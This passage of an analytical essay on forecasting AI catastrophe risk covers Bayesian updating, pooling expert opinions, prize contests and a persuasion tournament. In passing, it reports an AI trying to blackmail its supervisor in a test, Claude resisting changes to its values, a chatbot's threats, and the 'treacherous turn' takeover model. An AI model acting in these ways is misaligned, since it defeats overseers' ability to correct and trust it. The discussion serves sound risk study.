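By 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He explains why in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023). His earlier estimate was 5% overall, with a 65% chance that dangerously capable systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, which implied a risk of only about 8% if they were. He then imagined facing a machine that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, or billions of such machines, and realised that he would put the risk above 8%.

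This is a better argument than the general complaint about 95% confidence, because it tests one of Carlsmith's conditional probabilities against another judgement he already held. It works only if the imagined fear is a good guide to the risk. Carlsmith points out that someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise her estimate of a crash today because she knows she will panic on the plane. He puts more trust in his future self's fear of AI, since by then he will have seen more of it. A reader who expects her future self to be overawed by a fluent machine has less reason to raise her estimate.

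He also thinks that people's instincts lag behind what they explicitly believe, much as a recruit may know that war is terrible and still be shocked by the trenches. In April 2023, he read about an experiment in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated village and organised a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation ourselves. A friend had told him months before that such experiments were coming, and he hadn't doubted it, so the paper added almost nothing to what he knew and only made something he already expected easier to picture.

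### What a forecaster can expect to believe later

If H is a catastrophe and E is some future observation, then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E).

The right-hand side is the average of the forecaster's possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each. Her present estimate must therefore equal the estimate she expects to have later. In Carlsmith's example, a person thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. She would put the risk of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

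She can predict the likely direction of her next change, because her estimate will probably rise to 50%. But she can't expect it to rise on average, because the less likely change is a much larger fall. If she says 18% today and knows that she will probably say 50% later, a trader could profit from her. She would agree now to sell cheaply a ticket that pays $100 if doom comes, with the sale going through only if GPT-6 proves frightening, and she would regret the price if it did.

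The rule limits how far anyone can expect their estimate to move. A forecaster at 5% cannot expect an even chance of ending at 20% or more, because those cases alone would contribute at least 10 percentage points to the average. Her chance of ever reaching 20% is at most 5/20, or one in four. This limit holds even if her estimate could later fall again. If she froze it the first time it reached 20%, the average across all cases would still have to be 5%, so she could freeze it in at most a quarter of them. The chance can be as high as one in four only if her estimate falls to zero in all the other cases. If it would otherwise end at 2%, the chance of reaching 20% is one in six.

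The limits are much tighter for very low estimates. *Predictable updating about AI risk* applies the rule to a figure from the philosopher David Thorstad, who has put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, though he doubts that such estimates make sense at all. Anyone with that estimate should think there is at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% certain of doom should think there is at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

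A person can be likely to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. In it, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign after a mile that says so. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will rise to 10%. Then you will probably go over a small waterfall and survive. AI may be similar, if people learn that powerful systems are coming before they learn whether those systems are safe. But the missing sign only justifies a rise from 8% to 10%. Someone who jumps to 50% either has other evidence or didn't believe the original 8%.

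### Which recent developments were foreseeable

An observation that a forecaster expected can't raise her estimate much. From the formula above, P(H|E) is at most P(H)/P(E). If her estimate starts at 5%, seeing a development she thought 80% likely can raise it to at most 6.25%. The limit is 10% if she thought the development 50% likely, and 50% if she thought it 10% likely.

Much of what happened in 2025 and 2026 was foreseeable in May 2023, when Carlsmith's essay appeared. He wrote that readers should already be preparing for GPT-5 and GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. He mentioned AI winning the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Hobbyists were already building crude versions of the internet agents that companies now sell. Microsoft's Bing chatbot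 had produced threats and manipulation in February 2023, a precedent for the test in which Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor. Someone who expected most of this and still became several times more worried when it happened should suspect that her earlier estimate was wrong.

The speed of progress was harder to foresee. In 2022, the grant-maker Nick Beckstead put the chance of AGI by 2043 at only 20%, while in April 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of transformative AI was 2032. People who shared Beckstead's view have been surprised and have reason to revise their estimates. But if they also shared Carlsmith's original view of the later steps, becoming certain that dangerous systems are coming would raise their overall estimate only to the 8% that Carlsmith found too low. They would need a separate argument to go higher.

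She can make such revisions easier to check by writing down her expectations in advance. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a post prompted by Carlsmith's essay, lists what its author expects from AI over the following year or so and how to respond if those predictions fail.

### Learning without new facts

Some arguments change a person's mind without telling her anything new about the world. Asked whether 2,047 is prime, she might say that it probably is. If somebody then shows her that 23 × 89 = 2,047, her probability drops to zero, although she could have worked this out herself. Bayes' rule describes an ideal reasoner who sees every consequence of her beliefs at once, but real people work out the consequences slowly, and an argument can help them do it faster.

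A large change of mind without new evidence isn't always a mistake. Carlsmith imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, then thinks again and says one in 10⁴⁰. By the rule for expected beliefs, she should have thought she had at most a one in ten billion chance of ever moving that high. But she never had a settled probability that the rule could apply to. Carlsmith says much the same about his own revision. By the rule, he should have thought in 2021 that he had at most an even chance of ever doubling his 5% estimate. He isn't sure he received enough new evidence to justify the change, and thinks it best to admit that he was simply wrong. This seems right, because keeping a bad estimate just to be consistent would preserve the error.

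Repeated swings are harder to justify. One reader of the essay calculated how likely a forecaster should be to move from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise can have a probability of at most 2/3 and each fall at most 7/8, so she should have given the whole sequence a probability below 0.5%. Grace suggests that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at a time, and that different parts come to mind on different days. If so, someone whose estimate varies between 1% and 10% with her mood would do better to report an average over several days than her estimate after reading a frightening essay.

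### When the speaker chooses the evidence

An advocate can mislead people using only true statements, because what a statement implies depends on how the speaker chose it. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both biases equally likely beforehand. Somebody tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. If the speaker chose those three tosses before seeing the results, each head has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the chance that the coin favours heads is 8/9, or 89%. If the speaker instead reported every head, the other seven tosses were tails, so the combined ratio is 2³/2⁷, or 1/16, and the chance is about 6%.

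If an essay describes three experiments in which AI systems deceived their testers, the reader still needs to know how many experiments there were and what happened in the rest. The same is true if the essay describes three systems that behaved well.

A weak argument from a selective speaker can count against its conclusion. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* models this with arguments of varying strength, some of which the listener never sees. Suppose a well-informed campaigner has an hour to persuade the forecaster and offers only a weak analogy. The forecaster thinks such a campaigner would have nothing better to say 20% of the time if the danger were real and 60% if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, so her estimate should fall from 5% to 1.7%.

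Yudkowsky warns that people can abuse this reasoning by dismissing any unwelcome argument on the grounds that its author chose the evidence. A person who dislikes an argument usually knows her own side's best points already, so she can't assume that the speaker is hiding further facts in her favour, and the facts against her view are still evidence. Suspicion makes more sense when someone is new to a subject and has heard only one side. Hearing an advocate for each side helps, though Yudkowsky thinks it is still slightly worse than having one curious person look at everything.

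### Arguments too persuasive to trust

Some people can make almost anything sound convincing. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls a friend who complained that people hear a valid argument and still don't accept its conclusion. The friend said they lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. Alexander agreed at first, then decided that this skill would be a disaster for most people. He could out-argue someone with little education whether or not he was right, and experts could do the same to him. He had read fringe histories of the ancient world that convinced him, and then rebuttals that convinced him just as thoroughly, so finding an argument convincing told him very little in that subject.

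Suppose a reader finds 90% of the arguments for true conclusions in some field convincing, and 80% of those for false ones. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and should raise her estimate from 5% to only 5.6%. If she learns enough to be convinced by only 30% of the arguments for false conclusions, and still by 90% of those for true ones, the ratio rises to 3 and being convinced should raise her estimate from 5% to 13.6%. She can roughly gauge how well she distinguishes the two kinds of argument by reading the best rebuttal of each argument that convinces her and counting how often she changes her mind back.

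A person who discounts every argument for a higher estimate will dismiss real dangers along with imaginary ones. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction in uranium at about 10%, and in 1942 his team produced one. People retell this story because Fermi's doubts proved wrong, so it is also selected evidence. Still, it shows that a sensible scientist can be too slow to follow an argument from known physics.

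A sceptic's estimate should also reflect the evidence she expects to see, so she can't simply wait until more respectable people are convinced. Carlsmith considers somebody who puts the risk below 0.1% until a leading journal publishes the case for it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper within a few years, and that it would raise her estimate above 1%, her estimate should already be above 0.1%.

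### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two philanthropic organisations have offered money for arguments that changed their estimates. The first was the Future Fund, whose money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Beckstead, who worked there, announced the contest in September 2022 and published his own probabilities as the estimates for entrants to try to change.

| Question | Beckstead's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
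|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

On the first question, which started at 15%, an entrant needed a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favor of catastrophe to reach 35% and 17 to reach 75%. A ratio of about 2.3 against catastrophe would have been enough to reach 7%, and 5.7 to reach 3%, so reassuring arguments could win with weaker evidence. The rule for expected beliefs also limits how much Beckstead could have expected to pay for alarming arguments, since at 15% he should have put the chance of ever reaching 75% at no more than one in five.

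A reader pointed out that these thresholds rewarded one-sided essays, since an entrant with evidence in both directions would earn more by leaving out one side, and proposed paying for every shift in proportion to its size. Another replied that small shifts are worth much less to a funder because they rarely change a decision. Others complained that they didn't know which of Beckstead's beliefs his estimates depended on. Beckstead arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some entries and award their own prizes, to reassure entrants who doubted that the fund would judge fairly. The contest never got a proper test, because FTX filed for bankruptcy within weeks, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that payment had become very unlikely.

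Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, launched a successor in March 2023. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered $225,000 for essays on when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's contest rules (2023) set no thresholds. Two-thirds of the marks were for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest were for clarifying concepts. The judges, all Open Philanthropy staff, initially put the probability of existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, at anywhere from about 5% to about 50%. Moving someone from the low end of that range to the high end would take a likelihood ratio of 19.

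The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists six winners:

| Prize | Author | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | Financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly escape control as it improves |
| $37,500 | Wheaton | AI systems that fake good behaviour are less than 1% likely by default |
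| $37,500 | Freitas-Groff | Reference classes can supply starting probabilities for AI catastrophe |
| $25,000 | Cohen | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Bates | Uncertainty about each step lowers the typical estimate |

Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its account of the 2022 tournament, and called that account the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

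Several readers took the list as a sign that Open Philanthropy had become less worried. Schukraft replied that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The contest had looked for the best challenges to those views, so it was no surprise that the winners were more sceptical. Their scepticism is therefore poor evidence of how the judges' beliefs changed, and even poorer evidence of what the 135 entries supported as a whole.

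It is harder to say why the judges moved so little. In a discussion of *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft expected most entries to come from people who already shared the staff's outlook, and worried that the judges might miss a good point made in an unfamiliar style. The judges may also have already known the best arguments. Readers asked for figures, but Schukraft's reply gave none. Without each judge's estimate before and after reading, an outsider can't tell whether the essays were weak, familiar or unfairly resisted.

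## Weighing another person's probability

A forecaster sometimes learns another person's probability without learning the reasons for it. Suppose she puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 5%, and an expert tells her he puts it at 30%. He may have evidence she lacks, or he may have judged the same evidence better or worse than she did. How much should his number alone change her estimate?

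In principle, a person who hears someone else give a scenario a probability of 30% should use Bayes' rule and multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio of his saying 30%. In practice, she probably doesn't have that ratio. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, accept Bayes' rule as the standard, but point out that someone who has just met a professor can't already have probabilities for everything the professor might believe. With two claims to judge and two advisers who answer in multiples of 10%, she would need to consider more than 300,000 combinations, so people look for simpler rules.

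### When equals disagree

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between "epistemic peers", who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) retell a well-known case from the philosopher David Christensen. Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly. One works out in his head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. Christensen thinks both should lose confidence and treat the two answers as equally likely. He also thinks each must explain the disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute. The first diner can't use his answer of $43 as evidence that his friend made a mistake, but he could point out that she is very tired.

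In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the "equal weight view", on which a person should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as her own. If she thought beforehand that they were equally likely to be right, it would be absurd to count the disagreement as evidence that she is the better judge. Elga extends the view to advisers who are better or worse judges than she is. A "guru", whose judgement she trusts completely, is one extreme. She should believe whatever she expects the guru would believe after hearing any extra evidence she has.

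Thomas Kelly objects that the original evidence still matters. He first argued that two peers' opposing opinions cancel out, so the diner who calculated correctly can keep his answer. He now holds that a peer's opinion is evidence to weigh alongside the original evidence, and that how far to move depends on the strength of both. Jennifer Lackey gives an extreme case, in which a colleague insists that 2 + 2 is not 4 and the sensible response is to suspect that something is wrong with the colleague.

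Another problem for the equal weight view is that it applies to itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, observes that not everyone believes the view, so by its own standard, anyone who does should become less confident in it after learning that her peers disagree.

Kelly's later position seems the most reasonable of these. If the forecaster finds that the expert multiplied his steps wrongly, she has no reason to move her probability halfway to his. But Kelly's position is little help when she can't tell which of them made a mistake, since people who reason badly also think the evidence is on their side. It is also hard to say who counts as a peer on AI risk. If she has to judge the expert's reliability without using her own views about AI, she has little evidence except his qualifications and his record on other questions.

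### Six answers from two numbers

Easwaran and colleagues argue that giving two people's probabilities equal weight requires only that the result stay the same if the two people swapped numbers. Several rules meet this requirement, so equal weight alone doesn't determine the result.

| How the forecaster combines 5% and 30% | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | 17.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13.1% |
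| Multiply the odds, if both started from 50% | 2.2% |
| Multiply the odds, if both started from 10% | 17% |
| Multiply the odds, if both started from 5% | 30% |
| Multiply the odds, if both started from 1% | 69% |

Her odds are 1/19 and his are 3/7. The product is 3/133, which is a probability of 2.2%, and the square root of the product gives a probability of 13.1%. Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the odds as the basic rule, but this seems to give a ridiculous answer here, because her estimate falls from 5% to 2.2% after she hears from someone far more worried than she is.

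The basic rule measures everyone's evidence from a starting point of 50%, so someone who ended at 30% must have found evidence against a catastrophe. In one version of the model, the expert rounds his answer to the nearest tenth. He then has a 3/55 chance of saying 30% if the catastrophe is coming and a 7/55 chance if it isn't, so that answer is mildly reassuring.

Few people would start from 50% on a question like this. When both people started somewhere else, the forecaster should divide by the odds they shared at the start:

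combined odds = (her odds × his odds) / starting odds

If both started from 1%, her rise to 5% required evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5, and his rise to 30% required a ratio of about 42. Together, these raise 1% to 69%. If both instead started from 5%, she has learned nothing since and should adopt his 30%. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of three friends in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny. If all three say the chance of sun on Saturday is 80%, none has learned anything beyond the usual climate, and the answer should stay at 80%. The basic rule would count the climate three times and give 98%.

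Someone who learns another person's probability can reasonably settle on a number higher or lower than both of the originals. For example, a doctor is 97% sure that a dose is correct, and a colleague who worked it out separately is 96% sure. The doctor should become more confident, even though averaging the two numbers would make her slightly less confident.

The 69% depends on the two people having independent evidence. If they have read the same papers, their numbers differ only because they interpret the papers differently. Easwaran and colleagues suggest then applying the rule to their opinions about what the evidence supports. Suppose both people think the papers support either a 40% risk or almost none, and at first found these readings equally plausible. Her 5% means that she now gives the 40% reading a 1/8 chance (odds of 1/7), and his 30% means that he gives it a 3/4 chance (odds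 of 3). Multiplying the odds gives 3/7, or a 30% chance that the 40% reading is right. The combined risk is 30% of 40%, or 12%, and more opinions about the same papers could never push it above 40%.

So before choosing a rule, she should ask the expert what probability he would have given before he learned what he knows, and which parts of his evidence she hasn't seen. She should also be suspicious of dramatic results. If they had both started from 0.12%, the sceptics' median in the 2023 exercise, the formula would give 95%, which would be a good reason to doubt that their evidence is independent.

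In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people's probability estimates must be equal if they start with the same probabilities, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. In the example that starts at 1%, each person could work out the strength of the other's evidence from the other's estimate, and both would move to 69%.

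Forecasters of AI risk seldom meet Aumann's conditions. They start from different reference classes, make mistakes in reasoning, and may use "P(doom)" for different events. Continued disagreement between two forecasters therefore doesn't prove that either is stubborn or dishonest.

### The expert as an instrument

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is still useful to someone who knows about the error. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace a similar way of using expert opinion to a 1974 paper by the decision analyst Peter Morris. A decision maker treats the experts' numbers as data, asks how probable those numbers would be in each possible state of the world, and updates by Bayes' rule. This is the right method in theory, but Dietrich and List point out that it is unclear where she could get such a detailed model of the experts. For AI catastrophe,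 she has no record of past forecasts on which to base the model.

A rough version needs only one extra number, the "break-even point", which is the probability this adviser could give that would be no evidence either way. Easwaran and colleagues illustrate it with a basketball fan who is always too hopeful about his team. If he says it has a 60% chance of winning, his friend might reasonably leave their own estimate unchanged.

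Suppose experts in some field tend to say 20% whatever the evidence. An answer of 30% then has a likelihood ratio of (3/7)/(1/4), or about 1.7, and raises the forecaster's estimate from 5% to 8.3%. If they tend to say 30%, she should stay at 5%. If this expert usually says 50% when asked about new technologies, his 30% is evidence against the scenario, and her estimate should fall to 2.2%, even though his is higher than hers.

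### What pooling rules keep and lose

Pooling combines a group's probabilities into one. A panel might do this to report a single figure to a government, and its members needn't adopt that figure as their own belief. Statisticians have compared pooling rules for decades, and Genest and Zidek wrote the classic review in 1986.

Averaging has two attractive properties. If all the members of a group give an event the same probability, the group's probability is the same too. The group's probability for an event also depends only on its members' probabilities for that event, so a chairman can't change the panel's estimate for an AI takeover by adding a question about pandemics. When there are more than two possible outcomes, only averages, weighted or unweighted, have both properties.

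But the result of averaging can depend on the order in which people meet. If the forecaster at 5% averages with the expert at 30%, and then averages the result with a second expert's 10%, she ends at 13.75%. If she meets the second expert first, she ends at 18.75%. If she averages all three numbers at once, she gets 15%.

The result of averaging probabilities also depends on when new evidence arrives. Suppose she and the first expert both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of catastrophe. Updating and then averaging gives 34.9%, while averaging and then updating gives 38.9%, so someone who controlled when the evidence came out could influence the result. The geometric mean of their odds gives 31.1% in either order.

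The geometric mean has a different weakness. Its result depends on how finely the panel divides the outcomes. Suppose the forecaster's 5% consists of 4% for takeover and 1% for misuse, while the expert's 30% consists of 5% for takeover and 25% for misuse. Taking the geometric mean for each of the three outcomes (takeover, misuse and neither) and scaling the results to total 100% gives a combined risk of 10.4%, compared with 13.1% when the only outcomes were "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe".

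Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when everyone has the same information and multiplication when each person has private information. If three climate experts each start much lower and reach 90% on separate evidence, the group should be more than 90% confident. Dietrich and List think averaging can represent a group fairly but doesn't combine its evidence well.

Averaging is right, however, if the forecaster thinks that she and the expert are equally likely to have drawn the right conclusion from everything the two of them know. Her own probability should then be the average, 17.5%. The arithmetic mean was right for Bates's simulated forecasts for the same reason. This reasoning stops applying when each person knows something that the other doesn't.

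### Ten experts who have read the same papers

Suppose the forecaster and ten experts all started with a 5% probability of catastrophe, and each expert now tells her 30%. If she treats their evidence as independent, she multiplies her odds by about 8 ten times, which leaves about a one in 67 million chance of avoiding catastrophe. If all ten formed their views from the same papers and conversations, they share one body of evidence, and she should end at 30%. If their combined evidence is equivalent to that of two independent experts, she should end at 78%.

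Easwaran and colleagues handle partial overlap by giving each person a weight of less than one. If five people count as only three independent ones, each gets a weight of 3/5, and the forecaster raises each person's odds to that power before multiplying them together. Easwaran and colleagues leave open how to choose the weights in general.

Statistics has a simple formula for a related problem. If n people's errors all have the same spread, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, then the average of their estimates is only as precise as the average of

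n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 2.0. Surveying more of the same people hardly helps after the first few.

For AI risk, an expert's evidence probably overlaps heavily with the forecaster's own. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence for assessing catastrophic risk from AI, so experts often give their best guesses. Those guesses rest in large part on published arguments, which the forecaster can read for herself. An expert's estimate of 30% adds even less if he moved to it because a respected colleague said 30%.

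Ten readers of the same paper do provide more evidence than one. In the restaurant example, everyone looks at the same bill but does the arithmetic separately, so five people who each get $43 are much more convincing than one. Likewise, if ten experts separately check an argument and find no gap, the forecaster should be more confident that its conclusion follows from its premises. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the premises are true, because all ten may have taken them from the same source.

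### Who becomes an expert

Most people who work on AI risk think it is large. This could be true even if most people who studied the arguments thought the opposite. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments, and 100 of them conclude that the risk is high. Half of those 100 take jobs in the field, compared with 2% of the 900 who were unconvinced. The field then has 50 worried people and 18 sceptics. If surveyed, about 74% of them would say the risk is high, although only 10% of those who studied the arguments think so. If sceptics are also more likely to lose interest and leave, that 74% would rise further.

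People who build AI are selected in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks that advanced AI has a 30% chance of ruining humanity's future is less likely to spend her career making it more powerful. Those who do may also have salaries and shares that give them a reason to prefer reassuring conclusions. This selection is messier, though, because some people join AI companies out of worry, hoping to make the systems safer. Averaging the two groups' estimates would remove the bias only if the two biases happened to be equally large.

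Selection doesn't prove that the experts are wrong. People who spend years on a subject usually know more about it, and a real danger would also produce a field full of worried people. To separate learning from selection, a researcher could record people's estimates before they enter the field and again several years later, even if they have since left it. The researcher could also compare experts' estimates with those of people whose employers assigned them to the subject, such as civil servants.

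A forecaster can allow for selection in the likelihood ratio. Suppose a safety researcher would have an 80% chance of giving an estimate of 20% or more if the danger were real, and a 70% chance if it weren't. Hearing such an estimate should raise the forecaster's own probability from 5% to only 5.7%. If an engineer with no safety role would have a 30% chance of giving that estimate if the danger were real and a 10% chance otherwise, hearing it from the engineer should raise her probability from 5% to 13.6%. An estimate of 1% is more informative from a safety researcher than from a sceptical engineer. These rates are invented, but anyone who quotes an expert's number as evidence relies on rates of this kind.

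### Which expert for which step

An expert on one step towards catastrophe may know little about the others. A machine-learning researcher can judge better than most people whether safe systems will be hard to build, which is Carlsmith's third premise, but has no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a trillion-dollar accident. Officials who have managed disasters, or engineers who defend power grids, would judge that better. None of these people has special authority on Carlsmith's last premise, which is largely ethical.

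The forecaster should therefore find out where she and the expert disagree. Suppose both multiply the probability that safe systems are very hard to build by the probability that, if so, society fails to contain the unsafe ones. Her 5% is 10% × 50%, and his 30% is 50% × 60%. If he is a machine-learning researcher, she might adopt his first figure and keep her second, which gives 25%. If he specialises in emergency planning, she might adopt only his second figure, which gives 6%.

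Dietrich and List warn that if a person's weight varies from one event to another, as it might when a panel weights people by expertise, averaging their probabilities for whole outcomes may not give consistent probabilities. Suppose the forecaster gives 3% to takeover, 2% to misuse and 95% to neither, and the expert gives 25%, 5% and 70%. If the expert's weight is 80% on takeover, 20% on misuse and 50% on neither, the pooled figures are 20.6%, 2.6% and 82.5%, which add up to 105.7%. Weighting the steps of a chain separately avoids this problem, because any set of conditional probabilities in a chain is consistent.

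Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, weight two experts in this way. The experts are Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had criticised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The model multiplies three steps on which the two disagree:

- People fail to contain the AI. Bostrom expects a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks that keeping up a web of lies is difficult, so an AI with bad values would give itself away while people could still stop it.
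- People fail to give it safe goals. Bostrom thinks that human values are very hard to build into a machine. Goertzel thinks they are harder to learn than most concepts, but not extraordinarily hard.
- The AI fails to develop safe goals by itself. Bostrom expects it to protect whatever goals it has. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on similar values.

| Step | If Bostrom is right | If Goertzel is right | Weight on Bostrom |
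|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| It fails to develop safe goals itself | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| Catastrophe | 51% | 10% | 25% with these weights |

Baum and colleagues chose all these numbers themselves, including the ones that represent Bostrom's and Goertzel's positions. They say they made the estimates with little effort, for illustration, and that some could be wrong by orders of magnitude. They also set the model's other three steps to 100%, including the creation of an AI that improves itself. If that step had a 50% chance, the 25% would fall to 13%. So the paper is poor evidence for its remark that the two men seem to agree the risk is major.

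Varying the weights given to two people's positions helps show which of their disagreements matter. Baum and colleagues gave the treacherous turn, the first step, a weight of only 10%, partly because the AI systems of 2017 could recognise faces but were far from able to outwit people. The 2024 experiment in which Claude resisted changes to its values suggests that this reason is weaker now. Yet raising the weight to 90% increases the total probability only from 25% to 29%, because the two positions differ by just ten percentage points on that step. Changing the weight on the third step from 90% to 10% cuts the total to 15%. A decision maker who could question only one more expert should therefore ask about the third step before the first.

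Giving Bostrom and Goertzel equal weight at every step produces 26%, while averaging their totals produces 31%. The first method allows for Bostrom being right about one step and Goertzel about another. If whoever is right about one step is more likely to be right about the rest, the answer should be closer to 31%.

The two experts also favour different precautions. Bostrom has proposed isolating the scientists on a single international project, while Goertzel thinks an AI would be safer if it dealt with many people as it developed. In the model, isolation makes containment more likely to work, but it may also make human values harder for the AI to learn. With the weighted figures, containment fails 51% of the time and people fail to give the AI safe goals 55% of the time. If isolation cut containment failures to 40% but raised failures to give the AI safe goals to 70%, the risk would hardly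 change.

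## What happened when forecasters and experts tried to persuade each other

A forecaster would learn more from arguing with an expert for a few months than from hearing only the expert's probability, because the argument would reveal the reasons behind it. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice arranged such debates between people who disagreed about AI risk, and both times most of the disagreement remained.

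### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Over four stages, participants first forecast alone, then superforecasters and experts held separate discussions, and finally they debated in mixed groups. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers formed the mixed groups by merging each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

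The institute could not pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so it rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It also tried bonuses for people who could both persuade the other participants and predict what they would say, in case these skills indicated reliability in forecasting distant events.

| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
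|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was similar for both risks, with the experts' median for extinction between seven and eight times the superforecasters' median. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Much of the disagreement about AI may therefore be part of a wider disagreement about how easily humanity could be wiped out.

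Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Some later blamed the format. One recalled that their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another could not remember a conversation in a comment thread ever changing their mind, and had wanted to set up calls. A third commenter wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

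The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them, and 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members take existential risk more seriously than most people do. One reader of the results noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts' median of 3% for AI therefore comes from a self-selected group, and could be well above or below the median for AI researchers in general.

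### Scoring people on each other's answers

The bonus for predicting other participants' forecasts drew on reciprocal scoring. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes randomly dividing forecasters with excellent records into separate teams and asking each team to predict the other team's median forecast. The teams can find out within days how well they predicted each other, even on a question about 2100.

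Suppose Team A has to predict Team B's median probability of extinction from AI. If Team A expects Team B to study the evidence and answer honestly, and thinks the two teams are about equally capable, its best prediction is its own conclusion from the evidence. Team B can reason the same way about Team A. Honest work by both teams is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither can score better by changing its approach alone. But it is also an equilibrium for both teams to answer 50% without thinking, or to secretly agree to answer zero. The method therefore needs rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive.

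Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe reciprocal scores as a silver standard, with accuracy about real events as the gold standard. They report that the two are highly correlated on short-range questions. But a reciprocal score can't reveal a mistake that both teams share. If both put the risk at 1% when the evidence supports 20%, both score perfectly. The method can also discourage a forecaster from reporting a discovery. Suppose she finds a flaw in the usual reasoning and comes to believe the risk is 10%. If she expects Team B to miss the flaw and say 1%, she will score better by saying 1% too.

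In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak evidence that the most worried participants misjudged AI, because people often assume that others think as they do. If the crowd's median is 1%, someone who believes 20% and guesses that the others will say 10% gets a poor score, whatever AI does later. Karger and colleagues report in their 2025 journal article on the tournament that people who were strongly worried about AI did overestimate other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

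### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

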